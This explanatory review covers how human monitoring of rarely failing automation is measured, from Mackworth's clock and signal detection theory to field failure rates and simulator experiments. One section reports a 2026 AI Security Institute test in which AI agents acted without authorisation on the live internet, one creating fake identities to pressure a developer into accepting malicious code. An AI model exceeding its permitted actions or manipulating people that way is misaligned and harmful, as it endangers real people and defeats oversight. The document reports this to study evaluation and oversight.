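# Failure rates in the laboratory and in the field: how human monitoring of rarely failing automation is studied

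## Failure rates, vigilance and why experiments make failures common

Human monitoring of automation means watching a machine that runs by itself and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots do this for much of a flight, and air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and inspectors on robotic production lines do it too. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves its operator two kinds of task, "to monitor" and "to take over". The second depends on the first, because operators take over only when they notice that something seems wrong.

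An *automation failure* occurs when an automated system does the wrong thing or does nothing when it should act. Some failures set off an alarm, but a *silent failure* gives no warning, so the operator has to find it by looking. Both kinds are uncommon in most modern systems. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes operators as passive supervisors of systems that "very rarely fail" but badly need a person when they do.

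When failures are rare, it is hard to measure how well operators catch them. One estimate for real monitoring work is one failure every two weeks. At that rate, to see each participant deal with 20 failures, an experimenter would need 40 weeks of that person's working time. Even 20 failures give only a rough estimate. If the participant misses 6 of them, the measured share of misses is 30%, but the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be 15% or 50%. Testing whether people do worse late in a watch also requires failures both early and late in the same watch. Laboratory sessions usually last an hour or two, so experimenters make the machine fail far more often than it would in service. A failure rate raised above the field rate so that a study can collect enough failures is called an *accelerated rate*.

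### Mackworth's clock

This research has used frequent signals from its beginning. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how British radar observers, on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, missed more and more signs of German submarines as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes his Clock Test, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour's rest. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes, by about 10% according to the chapter, and never recovered in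 an unbroken session. The rest break restored it fully. A telephone message after an hour, urging participants to try harder, also improved detection sharply, but a warning to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone had no effect. Psychologists use the term *vigilance decrement* for the fall in detection, or the slowing of response, as a watch goes on.

### Rates and their denominators

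Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, which was 12 of the 1,200 steps it took every 20 minutes, or 1%. A reader needs both figures to understand what the participant faced. A *failure rate* should therefore always be given with its denominator, whether that is hours, operations, sessions or operators.

Whether failures are counted per operation or per hour can make a large difference. If one operation in 1,000 fails, the operator of a workstation that handles 20 operations an hour waits 50 hours on average for a failure, while the operator of one that handles 2,000 an hour encounters two an hour on average. This difference probably affects how well operators detect failures. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that observers detect more signals when signals come more often in a given time, and fewer when the neutral events between them come faster, even where the share of signals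 among all events stays the same. An experiment that matches the field failure rate per operation but runs the operations ten times as fast therefore changes conditions that probably affect detection.

Some systems fail so rarely that most operators would never see a failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years puts in 80,000 hours, so about one operator in 125 would ever see such a system fail. For almost all of them, it would be a *first failure*, the first automation failure an operator sees in a system that has so far worked. Participants in an accelerated experiment see their first failure within minutes and do the rest of the experiment having already seen the system fail.

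*Prevalence* is the share of inspected items or operations that contain a target or a failure. It is the same as the rate per operation, but researchers tend to use the term where people inspect things, such as X-ray images or luggage. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) write in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* that signals typically make up 2% to 5% of the events in laboratory vigilance tasks, and that the share in real work may be even lower.

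The *miss rate* is the share of failures that the operator does not detect. Its denominator is the number of failures, not the number of operations. An operator who overlooks the only failure in a year has a miss rate of 100% for that year, even if they judged every other operation correctly.

*Complacency* is harder to define. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards it, finds three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. The norm depends on how reliable the system is and how much harm a failure could do. Checking a very reliable machine once an hour may be sensible if a failure does little harm, but reckless if it could kill someone. Complacency here therefore means checking an automated system less than its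 real reliability and the stakes warrant. The same paper notes that researchers have often counted undetected or slowly detected failures as complacency. This is doubtful, because an operator can look at the right gauge at the right moment and fail to recognise the fault, and an operator who checks at a reasonable interval will still miss a fault that appears and vanishes between two checks. To show complacency, researchers have to record how often the operator checked and specify how often would have been enough.

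### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Signal detection theory* is a way of analysing decisions under uncertainty that psychologists first developed to study the senses. It starts from the fact that a miss can come from poor perception or from reluctance to raise the alarm. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short account of it. The theory assumes that each operation gives the operator some amount of evidence that the machine has failed. Failures produce more evidence on average, but normal operations produce some too, and the amounts vary in both cases, forming two overlapping bell curves along one scale. The operator picks a point on that scale and reports a failure whenever the evidence exceeds it. Each operation then has one of four outcomes, shown below with invented counts for 1,000 operations, of which 120 are failures.

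| | Operator reports a failure | Operator reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation fails | 84 hits | 36 misses | 120 |
| Automation works | 44 false alarms | 836 correct rejections | 880 |

The hit rate *H* is 84/120, or 0.70, and the miss rate is the remaining 0.30. The false-alarm rate *F* is 44/880, or 0.05. Two measures follow from these rates, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the methods for computing them:

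d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations. *Sensitivity* (d') is how well an observer can tell a signal from its absence. It equals the distance between the peaks of the two curves if, for simplicity, we assume both are normal and equally wide. The *criterion* (c) is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. It is zero midway between the peaks and positive when the observer is cautious and leans towards reporting nothing. For the table, d' is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17, and c is about 0.56.

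Suppose the miss rate doubles to 60%. If the operator can tell failures from normal running as well as before and has only become more cautious about reporting them, c rises to about 1.34 and false alarms fall from 44 to about 7. If c stays the same but the operator has become worse at telling failures from normal running, d' drops to about 0.61 and false alarms rise to about 170. A study that reports only the detection rate cannot distinguish these two operators, although the first might need a different instruction and the second a better display.

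The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) traces a dispute, running since 1963, over which of the two changes produces the decrement. Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that observers grow steadily stricter about reporting a signal over time and that this often explains the whole decline. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. The review adds a possibility that fits neither account well. Observers may have stopped attending to the display for part of the watch, and someone who is looking away or daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones.

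Low counts of false alarms and failures make the dispute hard to settle. In many vigilance tasks people hardly ever raise a false alarm, and as Skinner and Giesbrecht point out, a rate that starts at or near zero has no room to fall. A stricter criterion then looks like lower sensitivity. Having few failures causes a similar problem for hit rates. An operator who meets one failure has a hit rate of either 0 or 1, and *z* is infinite at both. Analysts avoid this by adding a small amount to the empty cell. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception and mental imagery, adds half a count. With one failure per person, though, the estimate comes largely from the added half. This is a second reason to use an accelerated failure rate, besides the time it saves.

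The accelerated rate may itself move the criterion, however. In the table, 84 of the operator's 128 reports were right, about two in three. If the machine failed only once in 10,000 operations, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.7 hits over those operations, so roughly one report in 700 would be right. An operator who has to stop the line for each report would then have good reason to demand more evidence, and a stricter criterion means more misses. The operator may even be right to accept them. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust the criterion to the payoffs of hits and false alarms, and that the best setting depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless stop.

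### How many failures occur, and how many the operator misses

A high laboratory rate affects two quantities in different ways. One is how often failures occur. In an experiment the experimenter fixes that number, and it carries no information about the field. The other is how often an operator misses a failure that does occur. The experimenter measures this one, and would like to apply it elsewhere. Both enter the count that matters for safety:

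missed failures = operations × failure probability × miss rate

In an invented example, 12% of operations in the laboratory fail and participants miss 30% of the failures. In 1,000 operations, that makes 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.30 = 36 missed failures. In the field, one operation in 10,000 fails and operators miss 60% of the failures, which makes 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.60 = 0.06 missed failures. As an estimate for the field, the laboratory count is 600 times too high, because the laboratory failure probability is 1,200 times the real one and the miss rate is half the real one.

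Readers applying the laboratory results to the field are more likely to correct the failure probability but keep the laboratory miss rate than to carry over the 36 unchanged. Multiplying the laboratory miss rate of 30% by the field's failure probability of one in 10,000 gives 0.03 missed failures per 1,000 operations, which is half the true figure. Over ten million operations, the machine would fail about 1,000 times, and operators would miss 600 of those failures instead of the predicted 300.

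The failure probability is also often easier to estimate than the miss rate, because engineers can use maintenance logs or component tests. Estimating the miss rate requires a count of the failures that nobody noticed, and a failure that did no harm may have left no trace. One remedy is the *inserted test case*, a known failure or target that someone covertly places in real work to measure detection. The person who inserts it knows it was there and can therefore record whether it was missed.

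Operators may miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer, in which case an accelerated experiment would need more than the simple correction. According to Hollands (2024), in *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect*, people searching for a target among other items miss disproportionately many targets when targets are rare. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*, and it occurs even though the targets themselves are unchanged. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes the same tendency in people who monitor displays, who respond more slowly to rare targets and miss more of them, increasingly so as the task goes on. Complacency should also make operators miss more failures when failures are rare. Operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust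 the system too much, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, and participants in an experiment with frequent failures have little opportunity to develop that trust.

The doubling from 30% to 60% is still only an assumption of the example. Besides facing a different failure rate than laboratory participants, many field operators have years of training and can lose their jobs or their lives if they miss a failure. Those differences could lower the field miss rate and offset some or all of the effect of rarity.

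## How often automation fails in use, and how operators perform there

Knowing how far an experiment's accelerated failure rate departs from the rate in real work requires the field rate, which nobody can observe directly. Companies, regulators and researchers count the events that somebody noticed, such as a crash, a takeover or a filed report, and divide by hours of use or miles travelled if they have those figures. The results differ greatly between domains, partly because the counts cover different kinds of events.

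### Recorded rates and what they leave out

Craig estimated in 1984 that critical signals in industrial and military monitoring occur about once every two weeks. An operator who watches for 40 hours a week would therefore wait about 80 hours for one. Mackworth's clock test gave 12 signals every half-hour, so the same operator would see 1,920 in that time. Craig's estimate is more than forty years old and uses a single number for very different jobs, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

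*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, reports that sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting a significant signal. This describes only what sentries detected, so it would be true even if they had missed an intruder. In 2012 three protesters got into a uranium storage site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They set off alarms, but more than two hours passed before anyone detected the breach, and they did $70,000 of damage. If they had left quickly and touched nothing, the guards might have dismissed the alarms as false.

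Aviation regulators set target failure rates because the most serious failures are too rare to count. In their certification guidance, American and European regulators ask manufacturers to show that a failure that could destroy the aircraft will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in 100,000 for a "major" one. Manufacturers calculate these rates from the design and from component data, and the results can differ greatly from the actual rates in service.

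The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed a false activation as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Between October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the system on at least three flights. One crew recovered, and the other two aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board. Even if all 387 aircraft in service by then had flown nonstop since the type began carrying passengers in May 2017, they would have logged only about 6 million hours. The rate was therefore at least one false activation per 2 million hours, or 500 times the limit for a failure that destroys the aircraft. It may still have met the limit for a "major" failure. Boeing could justify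 that looser limit only if crews reliably caught the failure, so by overestimating the crews it also underestimated how reliable the system had to be.

The crew that recovered wrote up their flight in the log, but according to the Indonesian investigators, they left out the continuous stall warning and the procedure they had used to stop the system. The same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew. Operators may notice and report a failure but omit the details an analyst would need to recognise it.

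California requires companies that test automated cars with a driver at the wheel to report their miles and disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automation shuts off because of a failure or the driver has to take over for safety. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, reported 212 disengagements over 3.67 million test miles for 2023, or one per 17,311 miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one in about 580 hours of driving. Waymo's figure had been one per 29,945 miles in 2020 and one per 7,965 in 2021, when it drove almost four times as far as in 2020. The software, the streets and the company's view of which takeovers were necessary could all have changed between reports, and the totals do not separate these causes.

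Disengagements have another flaw for anyone who studies operators. A driver who fails to notice a fault does not take over, so many of the missed failures never enter the count:

recorded takeovers = failures × (1 − miss rate) + precautionary takeovers

Suppose a car fails 100 times in a year. Its drivers catch 90 of the failures and make 30 unnecessary takeovers, so the company reports 120 disengagements. The next year the car fails just as often, but the drivers have become complacent. They catch only 60 failures and make only 10 unnecessary takeovers, so the company reports 70 disengagements. That is 42% fewer, although the car is no better and the drivers miss four times as many failures.

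Crash reports include some of the failures that drivers miss. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required manufacturers to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The reports don't include the miles driven, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Even with mileage data, it would take a great many miles to show that severe crashes are rare. Manufacturers can also report only the crashes they learn of, and they learn of them more easily when the car transmits data. In June 2025 the regulator shortened the list of crashes that companies must report, so a lower count after that date doesn't necessarily mean that cars are safer.

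AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. People intervene in their work so often that the rate is easy to measure. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reported that its staff intervened 3.3 times per session with its coding agent in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. These rates are hard to interpret because people intervene to correct mistakes, but also to add requirements or because they have changed their minds. Anthropic also released new models between those months, so the two figures describe different systems.

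The table gives each of these figures as the average time one operator would wait for an event. At Mackworth's clock, this was 150 seconds.

| Domain | Event | Rate and denominator | Average wait for one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and military monitoring (Craig, 1984) | Critical signal | About 1 per two weeks | 80 working hours |
| Aircraft certification | Failure that could destroy the aircraft | Target of less than 1 per billion flight hours | More than a billion hours |
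| Boeing 737 MAX, 2017–2019 | Known false activation of MCAS | At least 3 in at most 6 million flight hours | At most 2 million hours |
| Automated cars with a test driver (Waymo, 2023) | Disengagement | 212 per 3.67 million miles | About 580 hours at 30 mph |
| Coding agent (Anthropic's staff, December 2025) | Human intervention | 3.3 per session | Less than one session |

### Why a stress test does not give a field rate

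Institutes also publish failure rates from tests under deliberately permissive conditions, and readers can easily mistake these for rates in ordinary use. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations during one of its evaluations. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and pressed a developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

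The seven models tested acted without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, but the rate varied widely between them. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs in total, which makes its rate 3%. The other five models therefore took no unauthorised action in their combined 44 runs. The overall rate would probably have been higher if the institute had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs. With only 43 runs, Mythos 5's true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

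The conditions were highly unusual. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers to measure the models' raw capabilities. Classifiers are filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model is on sale in the configuration the institute tested. The task was an exercise in attacking computer systems, which most customers never ask for.

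If C stands for this set of conditions, the rate in use is

field rate = P(C) × rate under C + [1 − P(C)] × rate otherwise

The evaluation estimates the misbehavior rate only under conditions C. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one real task in 10,000 meets these conditions, and that agents misbehave in 8.2% of those tasks, which adds about 8 incidents per million tasks. If agents also misbehave in one in a million of all other tasks, the total is about 9 incidents per million. If they misbehave in one in 1,000 of them, the total is about 1,008. The institute's result is equally consistent with both totals.

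In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to examine whether the agents misbehaved only because they took the situation for a test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. The 10 runs are good evidence that agents can fail in this way, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents do so for customers.

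The incident also gives some idea of how quickly people noticed. The runs began on 25 July, and the security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Shivam, in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. The team then contained the activity within about an hour, but actions in the earlier runs may have gone unnoticed for days. The institute keeps transcripts, so its staff could look for those actions afterwards, and they have since scanned around 40,000 transcripts of older evaluations. Few other monitoring jobs allow people to look for misses afterwards. In cancer screening, later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that the readers missed, but when a sentry overlooks an intruder, there is usually no record to search.

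### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Much of the evidence on how operators perform in the field comes from incident reports. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. In 1994, Mosier, Skitka and Korte used these reports to study incidents of suspected over-reliance on automation, and found that 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance.

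The 77% figure is the share of reports that involve a vigilance failure, not the share of automation failures that crews miss. Suppose the automation fails 10,000 times in one fleet and 200 times in another, and crews in each fleet miss 100 of the failures. The miss rates are 1% and 50%. If 77 of the missed failures in each fleet lead to reports, and another 23 reports come from crews who saw the fault but trusted the automation anyway, a researcher will find a vigilance failure in 77% of the reports from either fleet. To tell the fleets apart, the researcher would need to know how many failures the crews caught, but pilots have little reason to report a fault that they corrected in seconds. They also can't report a fault that they never noticed, unless it had consequences.

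The way the incidents were selected may also have inflated the 77%. An analyst who reads that a crew failed to check an instrument has reason to suspect over-reliance and so to select the incident, and the same lapse then counts as a failure of vigilance. Still, the finding establishes that monitoring lapses occur in real incidents, even among trained crews whose lives depend on noticing problems.

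Lists of famous accidents also usually omit how many chances operators had to fail, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A list by See covers nine lapses from 1945 to 2013, including that of a Northwest Airlines crew who flew 150 miles past their destination in 2009. The number of chances is given for only one of the nine, in which baggage screeners at Newark airport failed 20 of 22 security tests in 2006. That total is known because undercover agents brought the weapons themselves.

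Studies of failed AI agents have this problem too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The study included only failed runs, and a run in which a response removed the error would often have succeeded and so been left out. The percentages therefore describe how uncorrected errors develop, but cannot be used to estimate what share of errors go uncorrected. They also depend on the judgement of Claude, a language model that annotated the logs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs.

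### Does detection decline during real watches?

Even if field records cannot supply a miss rate, they might show whether operators get worse as a watch goes on, as Mackworth's participants did. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this decline occurs in the field. Kibler argued in 1965 that monitoring jobs had moved away from the faint radar signals that the laboratory task imitated. See's contrast is still a fair summary of the objection. A typical laboratory participant watches one plain display for one kind of weak, brief signal and presses a key, whereas a baggage screener searches cluttered, changing images for many kinds of target and has to deal with whatever turns up.

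It is not obvious how these differences should affect the results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that Adams, another of the critics, found little or no decrement over several hours when people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which could produce a signal. But Jerison used three displays and found that detection fell from the first signal. Practice may be part of the explanation. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decrement, and many field operators have had far more practice than that.

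Adams's participants still missed signals throughout. A person who detects 70% of failures in both the first and fourth hours has no vigilance decrement but misses three failures in ten. An employer could easily mistake the absence of a decrement at work for good news about safety.

Another objection is that real operators seldom monitor without a break. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, trace it to Mackie in 1987 and to Casner and Schooler in 2015, who observed that people in monitoring jobs often get breaks from the task. Nachreiner found that unbroken watches of more than 20 minutes are uncommon. Mackworth's results partly support the objection, since a half-hour's rest fully restored his participants' detection.

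Even so, much of the decrement can occur within 20 minutes. Teichner's 1974 review, which See cites, reported that at least half of the final loss occurs within the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35. Nachreiner's finding is therefore a reason to expect a smaller decrement at work, but not its absence. An operator who answers the telephone for two minutes may also recover much less than one who rests for half an hour, as in Mackworth's test. Breaks in the field also carry a risk, because a silent failure may begin and end during one.

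Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, asks how far psychologists create the phenomena they study, and calls such phenomena "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by treatment. In his view, people become less watchful because someone forces them to monitor, and the classic curve of declining vigilance is better understood as a growth of inattention than as a loss of capacity. Wohleber et al. explain that he blames features of typical laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control, and that a real workplace need not have these features. Joel Warm and his colleagues held instead that sustained attention is hard mental work, which uses up a limited resource faster than the person can restore it. On Hancock's account, operators in the field should hold up well if they have interesting work and some control over it, whereas on Warm's they should decline wherever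 the job demands continuous attention, however well it is designed.

The wartime radar observers provide some evidence against Hancock's argument, because their detection declined during patrols before Mackworth built his clock. Their flights were long, though, so fatigue alone might have caused the decline. Defenders of the vigilance decrement also cite later field studies, such as Donderi's 1994 work on visual search at sea.

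One of the best tests in real work comes from the North American air defence command, NORAD. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) added simulated aircraft tracks to the live picture that operators were watching, so the researchers knew what there was to detect. They found no overall effect of time on task, but detection fell during the midnight shift, which ran from midnight to seven in the morning. See calls this entirely consistent with the laboratory studies, which overstates the agreement. Mackworth's participants declined within half an hour without working through the night, and most laboratory studies find the same. The NORAD result fits better with the view that working conditions determine whether a decrement appears, and that lack of sleep makes one more likely.

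Two other studies that See describes are realistic in many ways but measure something slightly different. Donald and Donald (2011) had 42 working surveillance operators watch 90 minutes of video from diamond processing plants. About 23% of them lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. This shows that professionals lose concentration, but the decline was not steady, and a lapse of concentration does not necessarily mean a missed target. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013) had 30 ships' officers stand four-hour watches in a bridge simulator for eight days. The officers took a separate vigilance test before and after each watch, and they reacted more slowly and had more lapses afterwards. They had clearly tired, but the test does not show whether they would have missed another ship.

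Studies of sentry duty produced results that agree with Mackworth's, but many of them used soldiers and realistic rifles while copying the intervals between targets from his experiments. Their agreement therefore does not show how sentries behave when almost nothing happens. A real sentry who saw one significant signal in three weeks of daily six-hour watches would have been on watch for 126 hours. At Mackworth's rate, 3,024 signals would have appeared in that time.

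*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) makes the most forceful recent case for the decrement at work. It cites a 2026 review, also with Sharpe as first author, that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings. If that holds for real shifts, even Nachreiner's 20-minute watches are too long. The paper also reports that the effects often exceeded 0.70 on a measure called partial eta squared, and concludes that time on task alone accounts for most of the variance in performance. That conclusion overstates the result, because partial eta squared leaves out the variance due to other factors in the design and, in studies that test the same people repeatedly, the stable differences between them. A high value means that performance changed consistently over time, but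 the change may still be small.

Their evidence that nuclear operators predictably disengage from monitoring is also weaker than it looks, because they cite a 1995 paper by Sarter and Woods on mode errors that drew mainly on airline cockpits. Research on actual nuclear control rooms is more mixed. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that, according to Mumaw and colleagues (2000), experienced operators can use their knowledge of the plant and its procedures to offset some of the decline. Their more cautious claim, that attention is limited but that job design, experience and feedback affect how much those limits matter, fits the NORAD result well.

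Sharpe and colleagues expect the problem to grow with AI, because operators will probably pay less attention as the systems become more reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gathers early signs of this among people who oversee AI agents. Users describe "approval fatigue", in which they confirm an agent's requests without paying close attention. Experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Much of this evidence is self-reported, which makes it a poor measure of how many errors people let through.

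Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent are more systematic. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, though complacency is also possible. To find out whether they watch closely enough, Anthropic would have to count the errors in uninterrupted steps.

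## Simulator experiments with frequent failures

In a simulator, the experimenter causes every failure and can therefore count the ones that nobody caught, which field records rarely allow. The drawback is that failures have to occur more often than they do in the field. Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America ran the best-known experiments of this kind in the early 1990s, and later researchers have often reused its tasks and failure rates.

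### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what is evidently the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

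These participants had to do three things at once: keep a drifting target in the centre of a window with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks to hold two main tanks at a set level, and back up a computer that monitored four engine gauges. Each gauge's pointer normally hovered around the middle of its scale, but 16 times in every 10 minutes one of the pointers shifted off centre, indicating an engine malfunction. Usually the automation detected the malfunction, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. In a silent failure, the automation missed the malfunction and a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before it reset itself.

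The researchers defined reliability as the share of malfunctions that the automation caught. In one group, reliability was constant. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half, so it failed 6 or 21 times in a half-hour session, or 12 or 42 times an hour. In another group, reliability switched between the same two levels from block to block, and the automation failed 11 or 16 times a session, depending on which level came first. For the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the researchers switched the automation off, and participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves.

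The psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop examining it. This led to the prediction that participants with constant reliability would become complacent. The groups did not differ significantly in the first 10 minutes, but the variable-reliability group caught significantly more failures in all 11 later blocks. After the fourth block it caught more than 80%, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. When the automation shut down, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

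The researchers could rule out several other explanations. The variable group responded no more slowly, tracked the target and managed the fuel equally well, and had been no better at monitoring the gauges manually. It also did not see more failures overall; its average of 27 an hour was between the two constant rates.

In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues report that these participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People can evidently see the pointer shift when they look at it, so the misses in the first experiment probably came from competition between the tasks. The instructions encouraged this, because the researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel since the gauges were automated. They also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants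 had to catch whatever it missed.

In a result that received less attention, people in the constant group who faced 12 failures an hour did not detect a significantly different share from those who faced 42. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. It is weak evidence that rarity has little effect, because people in the high-reliability subgroup met only two failures per block, and each subgroup had only six people if the researchers divided the 24 participants evenly across conditions.

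Both failure rates are also far higher than in real work. Craig estimated that an operator in the field meets one failure in about 80 working hours. The high-reliability participants met one every five minutes, or 960 times as often. With 96 malfunctions an hour, the automation would have to catch 7,679 out of 7,680, or 99.987%, to leave the operator one failure in 80 hours. The researchers suggested that complacency could limit performance even at 99% to 100% reliability, but this experiment did not test that. Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 follow-up used a single failure to get closer to testing it.

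### What happens as the automation improves

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested reliability again with a newer version of the same simulation. Their 65 students worked for three 10-minute blocks, again with 16 malfunctions in each. This time the automation was only an alarm, which lit a red warning when it detected a malfunction, and the participant had to find the right gauge and reset it. One group had no alarm. The other four had alarms that caught 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of malfunctions, so the alarms missed five, four, two or one in each block.

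The researchers scored the person and the alarm together. If participants responded to every alarm, the joint detection rate *J* depends on the alarm's reliability *r* and the share *h* of silent failures that the participant detects:

J = r + (1 − r) × h

so that h = (J − r) / (1 − r). The last column of the table applies this formula to the published averages.

| Alarm reliability | Malfunctions without an alarm, per hour | Joint detection | Implied detection of malfunctions without an alarm |
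|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 96 | 73.2% | 73% |
| 68.75% | 30 | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 24 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 12 | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 6 | 95.8% | 33% |

On these figures, the participants' own miss rate rises from 30% to 67% as silent failures become a fifth as common. Joint detection still improves slightly, because the better alarm leaves fewer failures for participants to miss. An employer who looked only at joint detection might not notice that the person was contributing much less.

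However, the implied figures are not robust. The 33% is based on 39 failures, three for each of 13 people. If participants also overlooked 2% of the alarms, and the scoring counted those as misses, the same group would have detected 63% of silent failures, and most of the trend would disappear. The differences in joint detection between the four alarm groups were also not statistically significant.

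Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence that people adjust. The two groups with the most reliable alarms spent a small, steady share of their time looking at the gauges. The group with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges increasingly from block to block, mainly while no alarm was showing. They took this time from the tracking task, and their tracking got worse while every other group's improved.

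Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should judge operators mainly by how they allocate attention and less by the faults they catch, because checking a gauge less often when it is monitored by a good alarm may be sensible rather than complacent. A participant who is busy tracking and can expect one silent failure in 10 minutes, lasting 10 seconds, would have to check the gauges about every 10 seconds to be sure of seeing it. Whether checking that often is worth the tracking errors depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, and in a simulator neither kind has any.

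Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reliability matters. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), whose work Onnasch and colleagues summarise, gave participants automation that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable, in three sessions of about 100 minutes. As reliability rose, participants detected fewer failures and took longer to respond to them. This may differ from the 1992 result because the experiments covered different ranges of reliability. The effect could be hard to see between 56% and 87.5% but large between 87% and 99.7%, where the failure rate falls from about one in eight to one in 333. If so, most experiments on reliability have tested levels at which it matters least.

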